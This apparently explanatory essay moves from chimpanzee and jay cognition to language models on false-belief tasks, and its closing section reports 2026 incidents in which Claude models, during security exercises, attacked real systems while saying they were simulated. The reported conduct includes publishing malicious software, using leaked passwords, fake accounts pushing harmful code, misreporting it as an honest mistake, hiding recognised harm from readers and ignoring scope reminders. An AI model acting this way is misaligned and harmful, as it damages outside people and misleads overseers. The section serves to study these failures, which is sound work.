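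The first two experiments count against the programs that use only the first or only the latest clue. A chimpanzee that stuck to its first clue would not have changed its choice when a stronger one arrived, and one that followed its latest clue would have switched even when that clue was weak. But these experiments hardly distinguish adding up evidence from using the strongest clue, because both strategies lead to the same box. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko that he thinks many other animals would pass these two experiments.

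The later experiments are more informative. A program that uses only the strongest clue would choose at random between the two remaining boxes in the third experiment. It would also predict no difference between a drop and a rattle in the fourth, or between a stone and a leaf in the fifth. In each case, the chimpanzees' behaviour differed in the direction the rational program predicts.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence explicitly, as part of a "reflective process". The rational program's success doesn't show this by itself, since the program only adds and compares numbers. In the last two experiments, the researchers also had to build the most interesting behaviour into the program. It ignores a repeated rattle because they programmed it to count the third clue only when it is new, and it drops the original clue after a stone because they programmed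 a stone to cancel a rattle. The chimpanzees had to work this out or learn it, and the program doesn't explain how.

One could therefore propose more specific rival explanations. In the fourth experiment, ScienceAlert describes the new clue as the sound of a second piece of food, and a chimpanzee may prefer a box that might contain two pieces to one that contains only one. In the fifth, chimpanzees may dislike boxes that contain stones, whatever they heard before. To test this, the researchers also showed the stone and the picture without an earlier clue, and wrote a separate program for those trials. A chimpanzee might also learn during the experiment that a rattle followed by a stone means no food. That would take some trials to learn, so the best evidence against it would be a clear difference the first time each chimpanzee saw a stone come out of a rattling box.

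Other researchers received the study warmly. Brian Hare, who helped to design the food competitions between chimpanzees, wrote a commentary called *Chimpanzees are natural scientists* (2025). He told Scientific American that the task was obviously easy for the chimpanzees (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*). Christopher Krupenye agreed that the behaviour involves some kind of reflection, but takes no position on its content. It is unclear how a chimpanzee without language would represent a thought such as "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box", and it might think mainly in pictures.

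An earlier experiment by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues provides some independent support. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes how apes chose between two boxes with rewards of different sizes, then saw the contents from another side through lenses that could make them look larger or smaller. When the new view conflicted with their first choice, the apes peeked in from above before choosing again. Five-year-old children also did this, but three-year-olds did not. The apes seem to have noticed the conflict and looked for a way to settle it, and they would not have needed to do either if they were only adding up the two views.

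Chimpanzees in the same study ignored a partner who pointed to the other box. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a new experiment in which they did take account of a competitor's choice, depending on whether they and the competitor had seen evidence. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had seen evidence than when only they had. The p-value was 0.043. This favours a real effect by at most about 2.7 to one, using the formula applied earlier to the apes and the cloth barrier. This result is much less secure than those with stones and rattles.

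### Specified and unspecified rivals

Van der Vaart and colleagues proposed a rival explanation specific enough to test, and on the present evidence it failed. So did the programs that used only the first, the latest or the strongest clue. These failures don't show that learning can't explain the behaviour, because anyone can write another program. But the new program would also have to make predictions and explain the old results.

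A vague rival seems safer than a program because it fits whatever happens. Probability theory puts a price on this. For any explanation L, the probabilities that it gives to all the possible results of an experiment have to add up to one:

Σ P(E | L) = 1

After a theft, jays might hide more food, the same amount or less. In an example with invented numbers, the stress program gives these results probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an explanation on which jays care only about onlookers gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The vague explanation that the behaviour is "some effect of stress or other" provides no reason to expect one result over another, so each gets about 0.33. If the jays hide the same amount, the result favours the onlooker explanation over the program by eight to one, and over the vague explanation by 0.8 / 0.33, or about 2.4 to one. A defender of the vague explanation can avoid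 this disadvantage only by waiting for the result and then giving it a high probability, in which case the explanation predicted nothing. A complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis avoids the disadvantage because it is as specific as its mindreading counterpart.

Mental-state explanations must also be specific enough for data to contradict them, and in the dispute about monkeys they were often vaguer than the simple-learning explanations. Jozefowiez and colleagues used a program to predict how often an animal should decline at each level of difficulty. The claim that a monkey knows when it is unsure does not specify how unsure it must be before it declines, or how quickly it should learn to use a new key. But in the chimpanzee study, the researchers wrote the mental-state explanation as a program too, so the data could have contradicted it.

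Changing a program after it fails is reasonable if the change leads to a new test. Emery and Clayton had found that only jays with experience of stealing moved their food after being watched, which the original program doesn't explain. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that only thieves find a bird in the next cage stressful, because only they have learned that trays can move between cages. So far this is a guess that fits a known result, but an experimenter could test it by letting some jays see trays move between cages without ever stealing, and letting others steal without any tray being moved. If the guess is right, only the first group should start moving their food after being watched. If experience of stealing is what matters, only the second group should.

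## Language models answering false-belief stories

Van der Vaart and colleagues wrote the rules that their simulated jays followed. A language model instead acquires its rules in training, mostly by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. That text probably includes psychologists' tests for mindreading, along with the right answers and explanations of why they are right.

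One such test is a story about a bag of popcorn with the word "chocolate" on its label. A character who can't see inside the bag reads the label, and the model has to complete a sentence about what she believes the bag contains. The right answer is "chocolate". A model could answer correctly by keeping track of what she has and hasn't seen. It could also have learned that in stories with a misleading label, the word on the label usually comes next. The second explanation is a learned contingency, in which the wording of the story is the situation and the next word is the act.

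Researchers call the presence of test material in training text contamination. Sceptics about chimpanzees had to suppose that the animals had once had the right experiences, but *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes false-belief stories as common in the text that models learn from. A right answer to a familiar story is therefore very weak evidence of mindreading. Even if a model did mindread in stories, that would not settle whether it has beliefs of its own that guide what it does.

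### The first results and the transparent bag

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models did about as well as children on false-belief tasks. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) puts its score at 75 percent.

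Tomer Ullman responded to the early results by making small changes to the stories. In one, the popcorn bag is transparent, so the character can see what is in it. GPT-3.5 answered many of the original stories correctly, but it still attributed a false belief to the character when such changes had removed it.

Ullman's test is more informative than one that only changes the wording. A model that has learned a general pattern, such as "the character believes the label", can apply it to unfamiliar bags and labels, so it could have passed many of Kosinski's new tasks. The pattern gives the wrong answer when the bag is transparent, and only a model that accounts for what the character can see should answer correctly.

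James Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on tests that included false belief and misdirection. Sahin and colleagues add that adults in that study also got some altered stories wrong. A model's failure on an altered story is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same one.

### Altered and new stories in 2026

Studies published in 2026 show that leading models pass the standard stories almost without error and answer most altered versions correctly. In some games that require them to act on what others believe, they do as well as people or better. They still fail on a few alterations and on some tasks in which several agents must coordinate. Most of these studies used models from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so some of the failures may not occur in newer models.

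Ullman's examples may have entered the training text, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on the same changes for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which can all write out reasoning before answering. The models passed most of the altered stories, but none fully solved those with a transparent container or those in which an object was on something instead of in it.

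In one of these, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. When Adu returns, he should be able to see that the flower is gone. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This looks like a learned pattern applied where it doesn't fit. De Haan and colleagues think instead that the story is difficult for a system that can't picture the room. They report no results from people on these versions, and some people might well give Claude's answer.

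A pattern can also show up as a bias towards false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025 for slightly older models on reworded stories. The character's belief is out of date in some stories and true in others.

| Model | False-belief questions right | True-belief questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
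| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

o3-mini did very well on the first kind of question and badly on the second, as would a program that assumed every character's beliefs were out of date. The first column alone therefore cannot show that o3-mini mastered the task. Averaged over both kinds of question, it scored 64 percent, not far above GPT-4o's 59.5 percent.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They tested models on 192 versions of 12 stories written for an earlier study, in which a character either does or doesn't see someone move an object. They also varied which of the two places the text mentioned first and which it mentioned last, so that a model couldn't succeed by, for example, always naming the first place. Of 41 models with public weights, 14 responded reliably to what the character had seen. The best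 were right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Larger models tended to do better, and the sample included none of the leading commercial models.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks" than when it described where John looks. The effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, so people may also have learned it from patterns in language. But what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

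In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that models get wrong. On some of the resulting stories, GPT-4o was right only 9 percent of the time. Such a search is good at finding weaknesses, but it would produce a low score for any subject that sometimes makes mistakes.

### Acting on another's belief

A model that has learned how false-belief stories end may still not know what to do about someone's false belief. Matthew Riemer and colleagues therefore argued in *Position* (2024) that tests should measure whether models adapt their own actions to others, as well as whether they predict what others will do.

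Ackerman's test is a team game. The player reads, for example, that a ball was put in a box, that the player's teammate B left the room, and that someone then swapped the ball for a banana. B must then name what is in the box. The team gets one point if B answers correctly. The player can tell B the answer first, but the team then loses half a point. Telling B raises the team's score from 0 to 0.5 if his belief is false, but lowers it from 1 to 0.5 if his belief is true. A player that always tells B, or never does, will make the better choice in half of the scenarios.

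Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When models had to answer without written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but some recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. Even these couldn't tell when they themselves lacked information that a teammate had. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task. Irrelevant events had little consistent effect on the models that answered without reasoning, but additional changes in what a character knew made them less accurate. Ackerman takes this as a sign that they were keeping track of knowledge. The result is evidence that the models weren't just responding to the general look of the story, but it doesn't rule out Lurz's kind of rival explanation, because a player that only kept track of who was in the room when each object moved would also have more to remember.

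Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual test. They told a model which beliefs some characters should end up with, and the model had to produce those beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people. But its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital, than the human group's did.

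Each task had a matching story with questions about the same beliefs, so we can check whether good answers went with good actions. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted successfully in 52 percent of the cases where it had answered every question correctly and in 31 percent of the others. For GPT-5 the figures were 82 and 73 percent. One might expect a bigger difference if the same grasp of the characters' beliefs produced both the answers and the actions, unless GPT-5's errors were mostly random slips, in which case its wrong answers and failed actions wouldn't tend to fall on the same tasks.

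Smaller models can show a much wider gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew or believed 99.4 percent of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9 percent of the time. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent, and something must have drawn the model to the wrong one. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2 percent, so it could evidently make some use of the belief, but it usually didn't without the reminder.

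The gap between models' answers and their actions also depends on how researchers choose the tasks. In *EnactToM*, by Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), several agents in a simulated house have different private information and can exchange only a few messages. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 6.7 percent of attempts but correctly answered 63.3 percent of questions about its partners' knowledge. On the standard tasks, it succeeded in 39.2 percent of attempts and correctly answered 27.5 percent of the questions. The program that wrote the hard tasks had learned from a larger share of examples in which models had failed to act correctly, which would tend to lower the success rate relative to the question score.

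### Looking inside a model

New stories and games make it unlikely that a model has just stored the answers, but they can't show how it reaches them. To investigate that, researchers can change a model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with very simple stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*.

1. In the first story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Asked what Carla believes hers contains, the model answers "coffee".
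2. In the second story, Carla goes first and uses tea. The model answers "tea".
3. The researchers record the model's internal activity at the end of the second prompt and copy it into the same place while the model is processing the first.

If the copied activity contained the answer itself, the model should output "tea". But Prakash and colleagues suspected that the model first identifies the drink only by its order in the story, then retrieves the word. The correct drink in the second story is the first one mentioned. Copying that position into the first story should therefore produce "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions.

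A language model processes text in a series of layers. When the researchers copied activity from layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, the answer consistently changed from "coffee" to "beer" across 80 cases. When they copied it from layers after 56, the answer changed to "tea", as if the model had looked up the word by then. If the model were only retrieving memorised answers, there would be no reason to expect "beer". The researchers altered an intermediate state and correctly predicted the result, whereas Whiten, in the debate about chimpanzees, could only infer such a state from a pattern of behaviour.

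However, each character in these stories knows only about the drink they poured, so the model could just be tracking who poured what. Other stories specify whether one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues found that the model then encodes this relation and uses it to add the observed character's actions to its record of what the observer knows. But a model that linked lines of sight directly to answers might need a similar mechanism.

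Sahin and colleagues asked whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs by comparing stories about people with stories about photographs. In one story, a food truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has driven out of sight, and the model must say where Alice would go. In the other, the truck moves after someone has photographed it, and the model must say which place the photograph shows. They also used short Python programs, in which changing `a` leaves `b` unchanged after `b = a.copy()` but also changes `b` after `b = a`.

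In the model Qwen2.5-14B, much the same components responded to whether something was out of date in the belief, photograph and code tasks. The researchers then took the difference in activity between outdated and up-to-date photographs and added it while the model answered questions about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer by 23.2 on its internal scale, about as much as the corresponding difference from belief stories did (20.9). Transfer to the photograph and code tasks was weaker.

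So the model seems to have a general way of handling records that no longer match the world. This goes beyond memorising a story, but it isn't specifically a concept of belief. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the model also has components only for beliefs. Using a general mechanism doesn't necessarily count against the model, because a false belief is, among other things, an outdated record. But a belief, unlike a photograph, combines with a person's desires to produce action, and the experiment didn't test whether the model represents that difference.

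### Controls from animal research

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, propose a comparative science of AI that would borrow its controls from animal research. They give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unintended cues from its owner, much as the chimpanzee Nim signed in response to his teachers' prompts. Image-recognition programs have similarly seemed to recognise objects while relying on textures, and they fail when images are changed in ways people can't see.

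They are equally concerned about tests that hide an ability. Dogs once seemed unable to track a hidden object after it was moved, but the container used to move it had distracted them, and later studies suggest that they can track it. Language models seemed bad at adding large numbers partly because they receive text in chunks that can group several digits. They did much better when researchers reduced this problem.

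Some controls are easier with models than with animals. Ackerman presented every scenario separately, so a model couldn't learn from one trial to the next, the way sceptics suspect Karg's chimpanzees did with the boxes. Researchers can also give the same model thousands of versions of a story. But they usually can't inspect the training text of commercial models, so their knowledge of what a model met before testing is limited, much like that of someone studying an ape raised elsewhere.

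Better controls might still not show that a model and a person reach an answer in the same way. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like process from human-like output. Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million choices people made in psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, including in Daw's two-stage task, but in some comparisons other language models that had only been given information about that task did about as well. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so a close match reveals little about how either Centaur or a person chooses.

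In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro objects to this kind of scepticism. He points out that we credit people, crows and octopuses with intelligence because of what they do, without demanding proof of a particular inner process, and that we don't dismiss a mathematician's proof because she studied similar problems. He considers the contamination objection unfalsifiable, since a critic can always say that something similar was in the training text.

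He is right about the objection in that form, which is as untestable as the claim that some past contingency or other explains whatever a chimpanzee does. But a more specific version makes a prediction that can fail: a model that only repeats the usual answer should go wrong when the bag is transparent, as GPT-3.5 did. A person who had read hundreds of false-belief stories with their answers would need a new test too. Da Pelo and colleagues also want evidence of how the model reaches its answers. That is reasonable if the claim is that models think as people do, but less so if the claim is only that models keep track of what others believe.

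Gilestro also argues that models are too small to have memorised their training text. A model like Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates that its training text was 30 to 100 times larger, so he concludes that it must have extracted general patterns. This is a good argument that a model doesn't store all of its training text. But it could still have stored the passages that appeared most often, which may well include the best-known false-belief stories, and "the character believes the label" is itself a general pattern that it could have learned.

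## AI agents that said their targets were simulated

The question of whether a model has beliefs of its own became practical in 2026, because several of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious cases, the models attacked the systems while saying they were simulated.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, each involving a different model. They occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

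The incident that worried Anthropic most involved the model Claude Mythos 5. It published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then entered a company's database using a password that one of these machines had leaked. In its written reasoning, it kept describing all this as part of the exercise. It once wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet", and in its next step it wrote that uploading the software to the real library would be wrong. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

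When Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, it said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September and now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Belief, momentum or disregard

There are at least three ways to explain what Mythos 5 did and wrote:

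- **Belief:** it believed that its targets were simulated, and attacked them for that reason.
- **Momentum:** it tended to carry on with whatever it was doing, and came to state that the targets were simulated because it was carrying on.
- **Disregard:** it recognised that the targets were real and attacked them anyway.

All three explanations fit the original run, so we can't choose between them by rereading the record. But they lead us to expect different behaviour if someone changes the evidence.

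| What the researchers do | Belief | Momentum | Disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add signs that the target is real | It attacks less | It attacks as before | It attacks as before |
| State outright that the target is real | It stops | It may stop for a while | It attacks as before |
| Show the evidence to a fresh copy of the model | The copy reads it as simulated | The copy reads it as real | The copy reads it as real |
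| Ask about the target later in the run | Its answer follows the evidence | It says "simulated" more and more | Its answer may depend on who will read it |

Anthropic tested such predictions by resampling. Researchers restart the model from a point in the recorded run, usually after editing the text before that point, and see whether it acts differently. They can repeat this dozens of times with different edits, which is impossible with a rat because nobody can return it to the moment before it pressed a lever. Much like the belief criterion for rats, the edits show whether an act depends on what the agent has been led to expect from that act.

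### Editing the evidence

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from action 58 of 1,881, when it was only exploring the systems it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the harmful software. They then added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, or signs that it was fake.

At action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11 percent of replays. Signs of reality raised this to 88 percent, and signs of fakery lowered it to almost zero. But the model took out-of-bounds action in about 45 percent of replays whichever signs it saw. At action 58, it did so more often, in 74 to 89 percent of replays, and again the signs made no clear difference.

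This looks like strong evidence against the belief hypothesis, since the statements changed and the actions did not. However, a model that believed what it wrote could have produced the same numbers. Let p be the probability it gives to the target's being real, B the value it puts on getting the flag this way, and H the harm it sees in attacking a real target. If it weighs these against each other, it should attack when

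B > p × H

If H is ten times B, the model should keep attacking as long as p is below 10 percent. Signs that raised p from 1 to 8 percent could therefore make it mention the possibility in nearly every replay without changing its actions. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 for a probability at one point, it answered 5 percent. They asked why it was going ahead in that case, and it lowered its answer to 1 or 2 percent.

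The researchers also tested a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. With that line, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. A belief with a threshold also predicts this, because the line should raise p to nearly 100 percent. The result counts against the simplest form of the disregard hypothesis, since a model that already knew the target was real would have learned nothing from the line. Perhaps the model partly knew the target was real, and the line removed its excuse for publishing anyway.

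Mythos 5 didn't always write as if it thought a real target was unlikely. In one replay it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". If it took both possibilities seriously, it must have given very little weight to the harm. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and on a belief-desire account it would be a fault in the model's desires as much as in its beliefs.

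The best evidence for momentum comes from a different edit, in which the researchers inserted a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last message in the text, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. That rate fell to 55 percent when one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, 45 percent after two turns and 40 percent after three. The reminder was still in the text, and nothing had contradicted it. A belief about what is in scope shouldn't lose more than half its influence in three turns, so something about the model's own recent activity seems to have overridden it. The researchers saw the same pattern in the two other incidents they examined closely.

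Resampling has limitations, and Anthropic trusts it less than reading a model's reasoning and asking the model questions, because researchers have more experience with the other two methods. A replay begins from a text in which the model may already have misbehaved, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. In longer replays, another Claude model makes up the outside systems' responses, which may be unrealistic. Other models graded most of the results. A badly calibrated grader would distort every condition in a similar way, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages.

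### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic also showed each piece of output from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions.

The gap between 79 and 1 percent exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a question, whereas the model in the run could leave the matter out and did so in 27 percent of its actions. Comparing how often each called the evidence simulated is fairer. The model in the run did so for 72 percent of its actions, and the copies did so for at most 21 percent of the outputs.

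The copies also hadn't read the instructions, and those instructions gave the model a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 100 times as likely as the real internet, and each new clue was twice as likely if the internet was real. The model should then have doubted the first few clues. But after seven independent clues, the odds would be 2⁷ = 128 to 100 in favour of reality. The clues weren't independent, because one very thorough simulation could explain many of them. Still, Mythos 5 kept collecting them for hundreds of actions and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

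The model's answers to direct questions moved the other way. The researchers paused the recorded run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software. It rose to about 40 percent after the model replaced its older text with a summary, which it did when the text grew too long. This rise makes sense if the accumulated record of the model's own attack was suppressing its doubts that the targets were simulated, but the belief hypothesis offers no obvious reason why condensing the same history should bring those doubts back.

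The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. This is some evidence that it concealed what it recognised, although an invitation to write privately may itself imply that there is something to confess. When the model admitted a chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 percent of the time.

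Two tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak evidence of the same kind. The first describes the activity in words. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these the tool's description included a sign that the environment was real, though the model had not written this. The second measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in comparable sentences. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive, and the first tool's descriptions can be invented. They can also reflect only the model's text. One description said the model was "building a justification for continuing", but the text was itself such a justification, so the tool may just have been summarising it.

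### Two models that responded differently

In another of the incidents, evidence about reality did affect the actions of an unreleased research model. The model's assigned target had shut down, and the model had searched for it on the internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Like Mythos 5, it read the evidence in a biased way, counting 31 percent of it as signs of reality, while a fresh copy of the model counted 66 percent. But it stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company.

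Stopping was apparently a lucky outcome. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed down only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it a separate 5.5 percent chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 200 actions would be

1 − 0.945²⁰ = 0.68

Anthropic notes, however, that the chances may not be separate, in which case the model might have gone on indefinitely.

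The replays show more clearly what the model's decision depended on. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed down. They also wrote the first words of its reasoning. It always backed down when those words stated that the situation was real, never when they stated that it was simulated, and 14 percent of the time when they were neutral. For this model, then, a statement in its reasoning strongly affected what it did next, as one would expect of a belief.

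When the researchers added an instruction allowing the agent to end the exercise without penalty if something had broken, it always did so within four turns of finding its target dead. This is hard to reconcile with an overpowering desire for the flag, and suggests that the agent otherwise carried on partly because it had no accepted way to stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, but it never claimed that its target was simulated. In 89 percent of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75 percent it said that it had permission. The researchers edited the evidence on both points.

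| Edit to the record | Replays with any action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user that access is prohibited | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected if the model already accepted this, but evidence about permission made a large difference. After the notice, attempts to change data or get round security fell from about 21 percent of replays to 2 percent, and most of the remaining action was reading pages. So Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on something like a belief that it had permission. It had not examined that belief carefully, though. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it did not cover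 them.

Choosing one of the three hypotheses for Claude models in general would therefore be a mistake. The same edit can stop one model from acting and leave another model's behaviour unchanged, depending on which of each model's statements are connected to its actions.

### Looking for a cause in training

Researchers who studied signing apes often knew only roughly what the animals had learned earlier. Anthropic had Mythos 5's training records and could search them for a history of reward that would explain its behaviour.

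Much of the model's training took place in simulated settings. In about 0.025 percent of training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated, which was true in those cases. If acting this way had earned rewards, the model might have learned to treat any doubtful situation as a simulation and proceed.

But training should make rewarded behaviour more common, and this behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on. In the group of computer tasks where it was most common, the rate fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late on. Milder forms of biased reasoning also declined, from 3.4 to 2.0 percent of episodes. Anthropic found no definite root cause. Rewards for finishing tasks could still have produced a general habit of persisting without making the model's excuses more common.

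Comparing two versions of the model gives better evidence that training matters. Anthropic continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with more tasks that reward the model for accepting that it can't succeed. On a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), the half-trained model's reasoning averaged about 5.2 in simulated tests. The version with the extra tasks averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Like leaving a step out of a pigeon's training, the comparison shows that learning history matters, but it doesn't show whether the extra tasks changed the model's beliefs, what it wanted or only its readiness to stop.

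### The October investigations

Mythos 5 was also responsible for the worst acts in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times in July and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted harmful code to an unconnected developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer objected, the model apologised for what it called an honest mistake and tried to add the code again, but nobody approved it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had enabled internet access deliberately this time, rather than through a configuration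 error, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In August the institute was more cautious than Anthropic had been in July. It was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

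The institute and Anthropic both published investigations on 23 October. For the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a variant of resampling in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the summary of its work that Mythos 5 had written just before it was due to submit the code, and replaced words that described the developer as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the developer's account was much older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. Finally, they either let the model continue, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

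After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, including all 25 in which the summary contained all 16 clarifications. If its true rate of continuing were below about 89 percent, it would continue in all 25 samples less than one time in 20. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 samples.

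These results count more against the belief hypothesis than Anthropic's do. A model that says outright that an attack would harm a real person is no longer assigning that a probability of a few percent. However, the answer and the attack came from separate continuations of the same text, and the question may have prompted the model to consider something in one that it never considered in the other. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real harm. A model could have the information needed to answer correctly but not use it when deciding what to do. Llama similarly identified a character's belief but failed to predict what the character would do.

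The size of the gap between answers and actions also depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the developer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The three samples in which Mythos 5 ignored an instruction not to attack seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an outright statement stopped it every time. However, Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had received, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a long summary that still listed the next steps of the attack. In one of the three samples, the model explicitly discussed this contradiction. Both results fit a model that responds to a clear correction but can fail to follow it when the same text contains a conflicting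 plan.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the developer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model said more often that he was simulated, as the momentum hypothesis predicts. Nothing the model had learned justified the change. In 18 of 25 runs, another model that reviewed the new evidence judged that it counted against a link between the developer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence favoured a link in only one run.

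The institute calls this motivated reasoning. Its researchers listed 15 invalid justifications that models gave, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file showing that the developer used an AI coding assistant, though a real developer would be just as likely to use one. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which is some evidence of motivated reasoning. But he was real, so invalid arguments for that conclusion may have been harder to recognise because the conclusion was true.

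### Why the newer models attacked less

The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that later Claude models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to this, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised a test.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise in 60 percent of samples, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in only 2 percent of samples, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. Their lower rates therefore don't necessarily mean that they would behave better when they didn't suspect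 a test.

Anthropic had found a smaller improvement in its own simulations in September. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models did so only in runs where they had said the environment was fake. They were right, so the runs can't show what they would do in a real environment they mistook for a simulation.

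A model should have less reason to hold back if it suspects that the victims are simulated, and more reason if it suspects that someone is checking its conduct. If the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, a belief would still be guiding their actions, but it would be about the examiners rather than the harm. To find out, researchers would need to vary the signs of a conduct test separately from the signs that the target is real.

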